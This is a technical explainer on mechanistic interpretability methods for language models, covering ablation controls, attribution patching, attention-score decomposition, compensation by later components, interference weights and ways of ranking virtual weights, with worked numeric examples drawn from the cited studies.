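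A 2026 forum post shows how much the choice between zeroing an output and replacing it with its mean can matter, although it concerns a head's effect on a feature and not the reverse. The experimenter trained an SAE on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B and picked a feature that responds to the second occurrence of a repeated word. On 2,000 artificial sequences with a repeated token, setting the output of head 3 in that layer to zero cut the feature's activation by 57%, while replacing the output with its mean over the same sequences raised the activation by 7%. The experimenter then dropped a half-drafted description of a one-head circuit.

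The zero-ablation result isn't enough to establish that circuit, but the mean-ablation result is weaker evidence against it than it looks. If head 3 adds 5 to the feature's detector on every sequence, zero ablation removes the 5 and mean ablation leaves it in place. The 5 could be a constant unrelated to repetition, or, since every sequence contains a repeated token, it could be the signal for repetition. Taking the mean from sequences without repetition would help to distinguish these two cases.

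Averaging the results can also hide a connection. If the head's contribution varies between 3 and 7, mean ablation raises the detector's input on some sequences and lowers it on others. As long as the feature responds linearly and the mean comes from the same token positions, these changes average to exactly zero, however strong the connection is. With mean ablation, we should therefore record the size of the change on each input as well as the average change. Removing head 6 reduced another feature in the same SAE by about 30% under both methods, which is firmer evidence of a connection. These results all come from one layer of one model, and none used resample ablation.

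Resample ablation replaces a feature's activation with one that occurs on another input, but for a sparse feature most randomly drawn activations are zero. The method is more informative when the two inputs differ in only one respect. For example, replacing an activation from "The teacher" with one from "The teachers" changes little besides grammatical number.

Steering measures what a connection could do. In the top row of the earlier toy example, the neuron stayed inactive with or without the feature. Raising the feature's activation from 2 to 5 makes the neuron's input 3·5 − 4·3 = 3, which activates it. If the feature never exceeds 2 in that context, the connection could affect the neuron but doesn't on real text. Ablation on real inputs is the better test of whether the model uses the connection.

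### Controls of the same size and in the same place

Any large enough edit will change the model's output, so we need to check whether this edit had a larger effect than a control that removes a vector of about the same length, at the same token position, from the same reader's input. Position matters because an edit at the last token can affect the next-token prediction directly, while an edit at an earlier token can affect it only through attention. The beginning-of-text token needs particular care because Marks and colleagues found that features active mainly on this token could have large effects on the logits while being hard to interpret.

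The simplest control is to subtract a random vector of length $z_i\lVert d_i\rVert$, but this can change the stream's length differently from removing the feature. Suppose the stream has length 10 and the feature contributes a part of length 3 that is perpendicular to the rest. Removing the feature shortens the stream to 9.54, so normalisation enlarges everything else by about 5%. Subtracting a random vector that is perpendicular to the stream lengthens it to 10.44, so normalisation shrinks everything else by about 4%. Removing a different feature that is active at the same token, with a similar activation and decoder length, avoids this mismatch. It is also a stricter control, as it was for weight scores.

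A claim about what a component transmits also needs a control that transmits something else. Quirke (2026), in *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, tested attention heads in three language models of 7–8 billion parameters. In Qwen2.5-7B, removing five heads damaged arithmetic with clock times by 1.875 nats, and restoring the leading head's activation in the prompt repaired 82% of the damage. Quirke then moved that head's activation from an addition prompt into a subtraction prompt, which raised the log-probability of the addition answer by 1.209. But an activation from another subtraction prompt raised it by 1.338. The head evidently transmitted something about the prompt, but the experiment gave no reason to think that it was the choice of operation.

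Quirke ran the full set of controls in only about 8 of 15 combinations of model and task, and none of the heads tested there transferred an operation cleanly. Clean transfer could still occur elsewhere, but these results show that a successful ablation and a successful repair are not enough evidence to name what a connection carries.

### Estimating effects from gradients

Ablating 16,384 features one at a time, each with many possible readers, takes a great many runs. A gradient gives an estimate for all of them at once. Let $\nabla_x m$ be the gradient of the metric with respect to the stream, which contains the rate at which $m$ changes along each direction. For zero ablation,

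$$\text{TE}_i \approx -z_i\; d_i \cdot \nabla_x m$$

This is attribution patching. It needs one forward and one backward pass, plus another forward pass if the replacement values come from a second input. To estimate one connection, we use $g_r$, the gradient with respect to the input of reader $r$ alone:

$$\text{PE}_{i \to r} \approx -z_i\; d_i \cdot g_r$$

Summing $g_r$ over all later readers, including the unembedding, gives $\nabla_x m$, so the estimated effects of the separate connections add up to the estimated total effect. The measured effects may not add up in this way because the model isn't linear.

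Marks and colleagues used such estimates to build sparse feature circuits. They applied SAEs to the attention outputs, MLP outputs and residual stream of Pythia-70M and Gemma 2 2B, and treated each feature activation and each reconstruction error as a node in a graph. They kept the nodes with large estimated effects, then estimated the edges between them. An edge is the effect of an earlier node on the metric through one later node, with all nodes in between held at their original values. This approximates path patching, but the endpoint is another feature or an error term. To identify a particular head's query map as the component that reads a feature, one would have to take the gradient at that map's input.

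With features as nodes, about 100 nodes accounted for most of Pythia-70M's performance at choosing the right verb form for a singular or plural subject, and about 500 accounted for most of Gemma 2 2B's. With neurons as nodes, accounting for half the performance took around 1,500 nodes in Pythia-70M and 50,000 in Gemma 2 2B. The comparison somewhat overstates the features' advantage, because a single error node can contain a lot of information, and removing the residual-stream errors severely damaged the models. Marks and colleagues also left the first third of each circuit out of this evaluation, since early nodes respond to specific words that differ between the training and test sentences.

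A gradient describes the effect of a very small change, and removing a feature is often a large one. Take a neuron that passes on positive inputs and turns negative ones into zero:

| Input with the feature | Input without it | True change in activation | Gradient estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | −4 | −2 | −6 |
| −1 | 5 | +5 | 0 |

In the second row, the feature keeps the neuron silent. One might want to find such a connection, but the gradient misses it completely. The same problem occurs with softmax when a head already attends almost entirely to one token. If a feature supplies all of that token's score of 10 and the only other token scores 0, removing the feature lowers the attention from nearly 1 to 0.5, but the gradient predicts a fall of about 0.0005.

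Integrated gradients reduce this error by averaging the gradient at several points between the original and replacement values. With the ten points that Marks and colleagues used, the estimate for the second row is 5.4, close to the true 5. They found that simple attribution patching was generally accurate for SAE features but underestimated effects in the first MLP and the early residual stream, where integrated gradients did much better. They compared effects of nodes, so their result is weaker evidence about edges. A sensible procedure is to choose candidate connections with gradients, then use path patching to test both the candidates and a sample of connections whose estimated effects were near zero.

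### Splitting an attention score into feature pairs

Gradients estimate how much a query matters but don't show which features on the key side it interacts with. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, calculate this with query–key attributions. They use the same expansion that gives the pair score $s_{ij}$, but fill in the activations from one prompt. Each pair of features contributes

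$$z_i\, z'_j\, s_{ij}$$

to the head's attention score for two token positions. A pair with a weight score of 0.3 and activations of 2 and 5 contributes 3. A pair with a weight score of 0.5 contributes nothing if either feature is inactive. So query–key attributions show which of the many possible feature pairs are at work on a given prompt.

The contributions add up exactly to the attention score if one includes the constant terms, the error terms and any rotary rotation, and treats normalisation as fixed. But the attention pattern depends only on differences between tokens' scores, so one should compare contributions across the competing tokens. Kamath and colleagues acknowledge that they can't yet find the important inhibitory contributions automatically. Large error terms also leave part of the score unexplained.

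The researchers tested their attributions by intervening on Claude 3.5 Haiku. One prompt mentioned Aunt Sally and later ended with the word "Aunt", which the model continued with "Sally". The attributions suggested that certain heads find "Sally" partly through features for the name of an aunt or uncle. The researchers reduced these features at the "Sally" token, but only in the calculation of attention scores in those heads. The model then predicted other common names for aunts instead of "Sally". In another prompt, which asked whether a banana is yellow, they suppressed a "yellow" feature and added a "red" one on the query side of selected heads. The attention patterns changed, and the model's answer changed from "Yes" to "No".

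These interventions follow a named path to the model's behaviour. However, in the Aunt Sally case the path ran through roughly 3–10% of the model's heads at once. This supports the claim that the features act through that group's attention, but not that any single head is necessary. The size of the effect also depends partly on how strongly the researchers steered the features.

### Later components can compensate

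Kamath and colleagues suspected that they had to steer so many heads because, when one head stops attending to a token, a later one starts. When they froze the attention patterns of the heads they weren't steering, they needed to steer fewer than half as many heads to get the same effect. Wang and colleagues had found a clear case of heads compensating for one another in GPT-2 small. When they removed all three Name Mover heads, which do most of the copying of the right name to the output, the logit difference fell by only 5%. Other heads took over, several of which had contributed little before, and heads that normally work against the right name did so less. They suggested that the model had learned to be robust because parts of it were randomly switched off during training, but they didn't test this.

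Path patching reduces compensation by later components but does not eliminate it. The edit changes the input to only one component, but the components after it can still respond to its changed output. A connection that the model normally depends on can therefore have a large local effect but almost no effect on the logits.

Later components can compensate for a change to the connection, so we measure the logits in two runs. In the ordinary run, later components recompute as usual. In the frozen run, we hold them at their original outputs, so the reader's changed output reaches the unembedding directly. A large effect in the frozen run but a small one in the ordinary run indicates compensation. The frozen run measures only what the reader contributes directly and misses any contribution it normally makes through later components, so we still need the ordinary run to measure whether the model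 depends on the connection. We can also remove the suspected backups before testing the connection. Wang and colleagues did this when they checked whether each head belonged in their circuit, and every head then had an effect of at least 1% of the original logit difference.

### Interventions can open a dormant path

Compensation hides effects that exist. The opposite error is also possible, as Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?*, showed. They studied experiments that take the activation for one prompt, B, and replace its component along a single direction $v$ with the corresponding component from another prompt, A. If $a_A$ and $a_B$ are the two activations, the edited one is

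$$a_B + \big(v \cdot a_A - v \cdot a_B\big)\,v$$

Now build $v$ from two perpendicular directions of length one:

$$v = \tfrac{1}{\sqrt2}\,(v_{\text{disconnected}} + v_{\text{dormant}})$$

The disconnected direction differs between the prompts, but no later component reads it. The dormant direction could change the output, but has the same value in both prompts. Suppose the activations are (2, 0) for A and (−2, 0) for B, and later components read only the second coordinate, which is zero in both prompts. Editing B along $v$ gives (0, 2), which changes that coordinate. The edit appears to have found a variable that the model uses, but the difference between the prompts came from the disconnected direction, and the effect on the output came from the dormant one.

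Makelov and colleagues found this in practice in GPT-2 small's name task. They searched one MLP's hidden activations for directions that change the output, and found one that seemed to carry the position of a name, although that MLP contributes very little to the task. They found similar cases in factual recall. Hidden MLP layers are especially vulnerable because they are wider than the residual stream. In Gemma 2 2B, 9,216 neurons write to 2,304 dimensions, so at least 6,912 independent directions in the hidden layer have no effect on anything later. They argue that edits to the residual stream are less prone to the problem, and they found a direction there that passed further tests. That advantage shrinks when the edit goes to a single head, because a query map of width 256 discards at least 2,048 of the stream's 2,304 dimensions.

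Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) argue in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* that the definition of an illusion is too broad, because intuitive and desirable explanations can also meet it. They attribute the cases found in practice to how Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their directions, but credit the examples with moving the field forward. Part of the disagreement is about what counts as a faithful explanation. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that a component might really contain two signals that normally cancel, and that an edit along one direction would separate them. They think this is unlikely because their results suggest that such pairs would have to exist in nearly every MLP on the relevant path.

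SAE features are less exposed to this problem than searched directions, because training an SAE doesn't reward a direction for changing the output. But an inaccurate decoder can produce the same result. Suppose the stream is (4, 0) whenever a feature is active, and the feature's decoder direction is (0.8, 0.6) when it should be (1, 0). With an activation of 3.2, the feature contributes (2.56, 1.92) and the reconstruction error is (1.44, −1.92), so their second coordinates cancel. Removing the feature and keeping the error, as one should, leaves (1.44, −1.92) in the stream. The input to a neuron with weights (0, −1) then rises from 0 to 1.92. The weight score also predicts this rise, because the neuron's cosine with the decoder is −0.6. The structural and causal tests therefore agree, even though the neuron's input never depends on the feature on real text.

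We can detect this in unedited runs by comparing tokens where the feature is active with similar tokens where it isn't. If the reader's input doesn't differ in the way the ablation implies, the measured effect may come from the edit itself. In the example, the neuron's input is 0 in both groups. A difference would not prove that the feature caused it, because other features may change as well.

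## Why can a strong weight connection have no effect?

A weight score covers only one of the quantities that determine a connection's effect. If a feature with activation $z_i$ acts on a neuron with input weights $w$, removing the feature changes an output metric $m$ by roughly

$$\Delta m \approx -\,z_i \times (d_i \cdot w) \times \varphi'(a) \times (w_{\text{out}} \cdot g)$$

Here $\varphi'(a)$ is the slope of the neuron's nonlinearity at its current input $a$, $w_{\text{out}}$ is its output weight vector, and $g$ is the gradient of the metric with respect to the stream after the neuron. The weight score only measures $d_i \cdot w$. If another factor is zero wherever the feature is active, the connection has no effect, however strong the alignment. Other components can also cancel a signal that would otherwise have an effect.

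### Signals that stop at the reader

A pair of features adds nothing to an attention score unless both are active in the same text. A feature for Hebrew prayers and a feature for C++ header files could have a pair score of 0.5 because their directions happen to suit the head's query and key maps. If no text contains both, that connection never affects the head's attention scores.

A feature can be active without changing a neuron's activation. Let $a_0$ be the neuron's input without the feature and $c = z_i(d_i \cdot w)$ the feature's contribution. If the neuron outputs zero for negative inputs and $c$ is positive, the feature changes the neuron's activation only where $a_0 > -c$. Suppose $c$ is 6 and, across the tokens where the feature is active, $a_0$ is normally distributed with mean −10 and standard deviation 3. The neuron is then active on about 9% of those tokens, and the feature raises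 its average activation by only 0.13, about 2% of $c$. If $c$ is negative, the feature changes the activation only where $a_0 > 0$, because elsewhere the neuron's output is already zero.

As with pair scores that are equal for every key, a feature that adds the same amount $c$ to the score $\ell_n$ of every position $n$ has no effect on the attention pattern, because the common factor cancels in the softmax:

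$$\frac{e^{\ell_n + c}}{\sum_m e^{\ell_m + c}} = \frac{e^c\, e^{\ell_n}}{e^c \sum_m e^{\ell_m}} = \frac{e^{\ell_n}}{\sum_m e^{\ell_m}}$$

A feature can raise attention scores without changing the attention pattern if it raises them all equally, because softmax depends only on the differences between scores. For example, scores of 4, 2 and 1 give attention of 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04, and so do scores of 7, 5 and 4. A feature can have this effect when its query matches something that all the keys share, such as a constant vector in the residual stream. If the feature adds 3.0, 3.1 and 2.9 to the three scores, only the differences of 0.1 to 0.2 between those additions affect the pattern.

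A change to one key's score may also have little effect, depending on how much attention that key already receives. Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, derive the exact result. If a key receives attention $A$ and we remove a contribution $c$ from its score, its new attention is

$$A' = \frac{A\,e^{-c}}{1 - A\,(1 - e^{-c})}$$

With $c = 2$, attention of 0.5 falls to 0.12. But 0.999 falls only to 0.993, and 0.001 falls to 0.0001, so the head's output barely changes in these last two cases.

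### Signals that something else removes

A second path from the same feature can cancel its direct effect on a neuron. Suppose a feature adds 4 to a neuron's input directly and also activates an earlier neuron, which writes a vector that adds −4 to the same input. Removing the feature from the whole residual stream leaves the later neuron's input unchanged, but removing it from the direct path alone lowers that input by 4. We need both results to recognise the cancellation.

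An intermediate layer can do the same to every later reader at once by erasing the feature's direction. If the layer writes $-\lambda z_i d_i$, the next reader receives

$$r + (1-\lambda)\,z_i d_i$$

where $r$ is the rest of the stream. With $\lambda$ = 1 nothing is left, yet the weight score is the same as before. The comparison of unedited runs with and without the feature can detect this too, if we apply it to the stream's component along $d_i$ just before the reader.

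A model can also weaken old information without erasing it. As Ameisen and colleagues discuss in an appendix, Heimersheim and Turner observed that the stream's size grows exponentially with depth in the GPT-2, OPT and Pythia models. They conjectured that later layers write larger vectors to reduce the influence of older information, because normalisation divides everything by the new, larger size. If the stream grew by 10% per layer, twenty layers would reduce an unchanged feature's share by a factor of 6.7.

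A signal may reach the output and still have little effect because other contributions outweigh it. If a feature adds 3 to the logit of a token with a probability of one in a million, the probability rises to about 20 in a million, which barely changes the predictions. The same addition would raise a token's probability from 10% to 69%. A large weight to an implausible token may therefore affect the predictions less than a much smaller weight to a plausible one.

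### Why superposition forces weights to overlap

Training could in principle leave useless connections at zero. But when features outnumber dimensions, it can't set all the virtual weights independently. Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025), in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, studied this in a network that compresses 100 features into 20 numbers and then tries to recover them:

$$x' = \text{ReLU}(W^\top W x + b)$$

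The ReLU function turns negative numbers into zero. Each virtual weight between an input feature and an output feature is an entry $U_{ij}$ of the matrix $U = W^\top W$, and equals the dot product of the two features' directions. Ideally, $U$ would be the identity matrix, with ones on the diagonal, so that each input feature maps to itself in the output, and zeros everywhere else.

Twenty dimensions make this impossible. Suppose every feature's direction has length one, so the diagonal entries of $U$ are all 1 and sum to 100. This sum equals the sum of the eigenvalues of $U$, and at most 20 of these can be nonzero. The sum of their squares is smallest when they are equal, at 5 each, which gives 20 × 25 = 500. That is also the sum of all the squared entries of $U$. The diagonal accounts for 100, so the other 9,900 entries must share at least 400:

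$$\text{average } U_{ij}^2 \ge \frac{400}{9{,}900} \approx 0.04$$

The typical unwanted weight is therefore at least 0.2, a fifth of the size of a wanted one. The same calculation for 16,384 features in Gemma 2 2B's 2,304 dimensions gives 0.019, slightly below the random-vector level of 0.021. So the average overlap that superposition forces is small, but among 134 million pairs of features, some overlaps will be several times larger.

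The network can work despite these weights partly because few features are active at once. In Olah and colleagues' example, each of the hundred features is active 2% of the time, so on average two are active at once. An inactive feature that receives 0.2 from an active one stays at zero if its bias is −0.2 or lower. The mechanisms that make a connection inert therefore also let a network store so many features.

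Olah and colleagues removed each weight in turn and measured the change in the network's loss to distinguish the weights that implemented the circuit from interference weights. They also trained a second network from a different random seed. The circuit weights were clearly positive in both networks, while the interference weights in one were unrelated to those in the other. In a more realistic network, which had to approximate a more complicated circuit, the two kinds of weight overlapped in size, so no size cutoff could separate them.

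Olah and colleagues, in a note they describe as very preliminary, give two definitions of interference that can disagree. The first is the difference between a weight and the value it would have in a network with enough room for every feature. The second counts a whole weight as interference if removing it doesn't make the loss worse. For example, if a weight would ideally be 0.3 but compression makes it 0.5, the first definition counts 0.2 as interference, while the second may count none. Turner and colleagues use the second definition.

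Overlap between features can also reinforce the signal instead of adding noise. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) shows that this can happen when features are correlated, because each feature helps to reconstruct the others in proportion to their shared variance. A virtual weight between two features that often occur together may therefore be useful even if neither depends on the other.

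### Weighting connections by co-activation

Measuring the loss effect of every virtual weight is too expensive in a large model. Ameisen and colleagues instead multiply each weight by statistics that show how often it could be in use. Let $V_{ij}$ be the virtual weight from feature $i$ to a later feature $j$, and $a_i$ and $a_j$ their activations. The expected residual attribution (ERA) is

$$V_{ij}^{\text{ERA}} = V_{ij}\;\mathbb{E}\big[\mathbf{1}(a_j > 0)\,a_i\big]$$

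The indicator $\mathbf{1}(a_j > 0)$ is 1 when feature $j$ is active and 0 otherwise, so ERA is the average amount that $i$ adds directly to $j$'s input, counting only tokens where $j$ is active. Dunefsky and colleagues had already computed the same average in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024). Because weak activations are often hard to interpret, Ameisen and colleagues added a target-weighted version, TWERA, in which tokens count in proportion to how strongly $j$ is active:

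$$V_{ij}^{\text{TWERA}} = V_{ij}\;\frac{\mathbb{E}[a_i a_j]}{\mathbb{E}[a_j]}$$

Suppose feature $i$ has an activation of 10 whenever it is active. TWERA then depends on the virtual weight and on how much of $j$'s activity occurs on tokens where $i$ is active:

| Connection | Virtual weight | Share of $j$'s activity with $i$ active | TWERA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large but never used | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
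| Large and rarely used | 0.50 | 0.1% | 0.005 |
| Tiny, features always active together | 0.02 | 100% | 0.2 |
| Strong inhibition that always silences $j$ | −0.50 | 0 | 0 |

TWERA is meant for cases like the top row, but the last two rows show two weaknesses, which Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge. The tiny weight scores forty times higher than the large, rarely used one, although it may be only a chance overlap between features that respond to the same text. The inhibitory connection scores zero because it stops the target feature from being active at the same time as the source feature.

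Ameisen and colleagues compared rankings by virtual weight and by TWERA for a feature that promotes names of games, in an 18-layer research model. Many of the feature's largest virtual weights led to features with no obvious relation to games. When they sorted by TWERA instead, more of the top connections made sense, and the list still included sensible ones from the original, such as a feature for ultimate frisbee. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) reports that TWERA-ranked connections also modestly help to predict which features change an answer when steered.

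They then computed the virtual weights of 1,000 features and checked about 150 million tokens for co-activation. Many pairs were never active together, including a significant proportion of those with positive weights beyond the 99.9999th percentile. If tokens were independent, such pairs could still be active together about once in 50 million tokens, so some of these connections may have rare uses. Ameisen and colleagues say the result suggests interference in the 18-layer model. Turner and colleagues later attribute the observation to Claude 3.5 Haiku, apparently by mistake.

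Ameisen and colleagues report a more encouraging result for Claude 3.5 Haiku. They gave it 10,000 prompts asking for the sum of two numbers below 100 and kept only the features that were active on at least ten prompts. Most of the virtual weights between these features were interpretable. Features for the numbers being added connected to features for particular combinations of digits, which connected to features for the sum. Restricting the features to a single task removed much of the confusing interference without any reweighting.

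### Measuring virtual weights in a one-layer model

Turner and colleagues trained a transformer small enough to measure much more directly. It has one layer, 2.9 million parameters, a residual stream of 256 dimensions, four attention heads and a vocabulary of 4,096 tokens. Because it has no normalisation, each virtual weight is a fixed product of matrices. They also trained a transcoder with 4,096 features to replace the MLP, and kept its prediction error as a separate correction so that the expanded model still gives the original outputs.

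They then multiplied out every path between tokens, positions, transcoder features and output logits. This gave 331,350,016 virtual weights, over 100 times the number of parameters. Attention accounts for most of them, since each head has its own set of weights.

They scored the weights in two ways. A weight's **effectiveness** is how much it changes the model's output probabilities, whether for better or worse. Let $\alpha$ be the vector of changes that the weight makes to the logits and $p$ the output probabilities. Effectiveness is

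$$\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}\big[\text{Var}_p(\alpha)\big]$$

where the variance treats each token's logit change as a value that occurs with that token's probability. This approximates the KL divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions, between the outputs with and without the weight. The researchers call it Fisher effectiveness, because the variance comes from the Fisher information matrix of the output softmax. For a weight $v$ from a source with activation $s$ to the logit of token $j$, it reduces to

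$$\tfrac12\,v^2\,\mathbb{E}\big[s^2\,p_j(1-p_j)\big]$$

The expectation is zero if the source is never active, and close to zero if token $j$ is never plausible when the source is active. For example, if the source has activation 1, a weight of 3 to a token with a probability of one in a million gives a score of 0.0000045. A weight of 0.5 to a token with a probability of 10% gives 0.011, about 2,500 times as much.

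For weights that lead to a transcoder feature, the researchers recomputed the feature's activation without the weight. Unlike ERA and TWERA, this detects weights that keep a feature silent. Otherwise, they found the new measure, effectiveness, quite similar to a version of expected attribution, and they don't consider the switch to it important.

A weight's **helpfulness** is the average rise in the loss when it is removed, so harmful weights have negative helpfulness. For a weight to a logit,

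$$\text{helpfulness} = \mathbb{E}\big[\log\!\big(1 - p_j(1 - e^{-sv})\big) + s v\,\mathbf{1}(j = t)\big]$$

where $t$ is the token that actually comes next. For a positive weight, the first term is negative whenever the source is active, because the weight takes probability away from other tokens. The second term is positive, but only on occasions when $j$ is the right answer. A positive weight to a token that never follows its source can therefore only be harmful.

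The researchers found such a weight. The model can complete ACETYLCHOLINE, the name of a neurotransmitter, by predicting "E" after "IN". But the largest virtual weight from "IN" to the output promotes "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training set. This weight's effectiveness is about a thousandth that of the most effective weights from "IN", because other paths keep "utions" improbable. The researchers believe this is the first interference weight identified in a trained transformer by its effect on the training loss.

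"E" has the highest total score, although none of the model's three main paths ranks it first. " Mrs" scores highest on the direct path from the current token and position, "ely" on attention, and "ATION" on the MLP, but all three paths give "E" a fairly high score. When the researchers sorted the weights from "IN" by effectiveness, "E" rose to second place, behind "T", which does follow "IN" more often.

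Even a complete list of a feature's large weights can be misleading. One transcoder feature is active on line breaks in blocks of code declarations, but its largest positive input weights come from token positions, which suggests that it responds to where a token is in the text. However, position also reaches the feature through attention, and the two contributions nearly cancel. Across 271 texts, a line fitted to the two contributions had a slope of −0.993, so their sum was roughly constant. At its largest, the sum was only about 30% of the amount needed to activate the feature.

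The input that activates the feature comes from attention to code tokens such as "public". This input is about as large at other whitespace tokens as at line breaks, but strong negative weights from those whitespace tokens keep the feature below its threshold. The line-break token has only a weak positive weight, so the feature's selectivity for line breaks comes mostly from inhibition at other whitespace tokens. The position weights cancel each other, but removing one without its counterpart would still change the feature's total input.

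### How many weights are unnecessary?

Turner and colleagues removed virtual weights in order of effectiveness, starting with the least effective, and measured the loss on text that they hadn't used for scoring:

| Weights removed | Increase in loss (nats) | Weights left |
|---|---|---|
| 45% | 0.00015 | about 182 million |
| 70% | 0.011 | about 99 million |
| 85% | 0.070 | about 50 million |

The model's loss is 3.38 nats, compared with 8.32 for guessing uniformly among all tokens. Removing 70% of the weights loses about 0.2% of this improvement, and removing 85% loses 1.4%. Removing weights by size did more damage at every level of pruning. But performance was much worse once only 1% of the weights remained, which is about as many as the original model has parameters.

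A large virtual weight can be useful. A feature for Chinese text has its largest weights to the East Asian full stop and to the bytes that begin Chinese characters. These weights are helpful, and its strongest negative weights sensibly suppress tokens such as " European". Sorting by effectiveness barely changes the list. Another feature responds to word endings in French and other European languages, but its largest weights promote Arabic script and are ineffective or harmful. Sorting by effectiveness moves the Arabic tokens down, but some harmful weights remain among the helpful ones.

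To see how common this was, the researchers measured the helpfulness of 1,111 weights across the full range of effectiveness. The least effective weights had almost no effect on the loss, and those in the middle included both helpful and harmful ones. The most effective weights were all helpful, and in every family of weights the most effective helpful weight was at least ten times as effective as any harmful one. Therefore, only high effectiveness is good evidence that a weight is useful.

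In a separate random sample of 7,765 weights, 47.6% had positive average helpfulness and 12.7% had no effect. Weights with positive helpfulness made up only slightly more than half of those with some effect, so total helpfulness is a better measure of useful structure than the count alone. The positive values in the sample add up to about 13 times the negative ones, and the researchers estimate that 2.4% of all virtual weights could account for 90% of the positive total. Accounting for 99% would take 13.6% of the weights, or about 45 million. These estimates add up the effects of removing weights one at a time, and removing many together may have a different effect.

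Turner and colleagues suspect that scoring these weights better would not make the model much sparser, and that choosing different features would help more. One alternative, described in *sparsely connected cross layer transcoders*, masks virtual weights during training so that each feature depends on only a few earlier ones. Choosing connections jointly may also work better than scoring weights individually. In *Matryoshka attribution*, Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026) use gradient descent to learn a ranking of components, so that the top-ranked ones together preserve the model's behaviour however many are kept. Their method scored 5.6 on the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, a public test of methods for finding circuits, compared with 1.95 for the runner-up. But that score is for connections between whole heads and MLP blocks on specific tasks, so it doesn't show that the method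 could find a sparse set of virtual weights for all text.

The one-layer study is strong evidence that large virtual weights can be useless or harmful. Its clearest example, from "IN" to "utions", connects two tokens directly, so a mistake in the transcoder's features can't explain it. The study's percentages are less likely to carry over to larger models. Some of the transcoder's features respond to several unrelated things, and the loss was still falling when training stopped. The model has only one layer, so there are no intermediate layers that could erase a feature before a later layer reads it. It also has no normalisation, so the strength of a connection doesn't depend on the size of the residual stream, whereas it does in Gemma or Llama. The study doesn't measure how often an SAE feature's alignment with a head's query map is interference, because its attention weights connect tokens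 and positions rather than SAE features.

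## How can a feature have an effect without a strong direct connection?

A feature can affect a later component through a component in between, even when its decoder direction is perpendicular to the later component's input weights. Suppose a feature adds (2, 0, 0) to the residual stream and a late neuron has input weights (0, 0, 1), so their cosine is zero. If a neuron in between has input weights (1, 0, 0) and output weights (0, 0, 3), the feature gives it an activation of 2. This neuron then writes (0, 0, 6) to the stream, which raises the late neuron's input by 6. Removing the feature from the whole stream removes this increase, but path patching the direct connection shows no effect.

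A feature with a low weight score can therefore still have an effect, even though the score rules out a strong direct linear connection. Besides mediated paths like this one, the feature can act through many weak connections, a large activation, or a change in the size of the whole stream.

### Following a feature through the later layers

The usual way to guess a feature's effect on the output is the logit lens, which multiplies the feature's decoder direction by the unembedding matrix and lists the tokens with the highest scores. This measures only the direct path, and for features in early layers the list is often made up of unrelated word fragments. *Query Lens* (Lee, Bang et al., 2026) extends the calculation to mediated paths, which run through later components.

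Their method uses derivatives. Call each later attention layer or MLP a block, and let $J_k$ be the matrix of derivatives of block $k$'s output with respect to the stream it reads. A small change $u$ in the stream becomes $u + J_k u$ after that block. Passing the decoder direction through all $K$ later blocks gives the change in the logits $y$ per unit of activation:

$$\frac{\partial y}{\partial z_i} = U^\top (I + J_K)\cdots(I + J_2)(I + J_1)\,d_i$$

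where $U$ is the unembedding matrix and $I$ the identity. Multiplying out the brackets gives one term for each path. With ten layers still to come there are twenty blocks and 2²⁰ paths, or about a million. Only one of them skips every block, and that is the path that the logit lens keeps. The calculation doesn't have to list the paths, because it can update a single vector block by block in one pass.

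The derivatives depend on the text, so this isn't purely a weight score. Lee and colleagues computed them on about 33,000 tokens. For GPT-2 Small, three samples of text gave nearly the same top 25 tokens for a feature. On average, more than 80% of the tokens that appeared on any of the three lists appeared on all three. One feature in that model had a logit-lens list that included "resil", "Haram" and "soDeliveryDate", while its Query Lens list included "forestry", "deforestation" and "WWF".

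To test the lists, the researchers steered each feature after 100 neutral openings such as "Findings show that" and recorded the 25 tokens that rose most in the model's ranking. In GPT-2 Small, the Query Lens lists contained 15.2% of these tokens and the logit lens lists 12.6%. In Gemma-3-270M, the figures were 10.6% and 6.1%. Query Lens led by only 1 to 1.5 percentage points in Gemma-3-1B and Qwen-3-1.7B, with overlapping confidence intervals.

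The averages hide a large difference between early and late layers. In a separate comparison, the researchers took 100 features from each of four layers of Gemma-3-1B, which has 26 layers:

| Layer of the feature | Direct path only | Adding paths through one block | All paths |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 1.0% | 4.6% | 4.6% |
| 13 | 3.8% | 7.2% | 7.2% |
| 17 | 15.4% | 17.4% | 16.1% |
| 22 | 18.3% | 17.6% | 15.6% |

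At layer 7, the direct path barely predicts the effects of steering, and paths through a single block predict them several times better. At layer 22, the direct path alone gives the best prediction. Adding longer paths never improves the prediction in this table, probably because their derivatives vary so much between contexts. At layer 7, this variation was 0.89 with all paths and 0.32 with one-block paths, on a scale where 0 means that the context makes no difference and 1 means strong variation.

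Even the best entry in the table misses more than 80% of the tokens that steering promotes. As in attribution patching, derivatives can be inaccurate here because steering is a large change. The results are good evidence that early features act mainly through later components, but a Query Lens list is a weak guide to what any particular feature does.

Lee and colleagues also propose that each layer reads features through its own small subspace, which they call a channel. For every pair of layers in GPT-2 Small, they fitted a rank-64 linear map from the decoder directions at the earlier layer to the later layer's responses. These maps explained 57% of the squared size of the responses to held-out features. The column spaces of maps leading to the same layer overlapped by 0.57 on average, compared with 0.15 for maps leading to different layers and 0.08 for random subspaces. But a map's column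 space contains its outputs, so the overlap shows that a layer *writes* its responses into a characteristic subspace. Testing what the layer reads would require comparing the maps' row spaces.

### Hundreds of weak connections

Few decoder directions are exactly perpendicular to a later component's input weights, so nearly every active feature contributes a little to its input. For example, a neuron in Gemma 2 2B might receive input from 300 active features, each with an activation of 5 and a cosine of 0.02 with the neuron's input weights, which is about the chance level. If the decoder directions and the neuron's input weights all have length one, each feature adds 0.1 to the neuron's input. Together they add 30 if all the contributions are positive, while with random signs their sum would typically be about 1.7 in magnitude. A single feature with the same activation and a cosine of 0.5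 adds 2.5.

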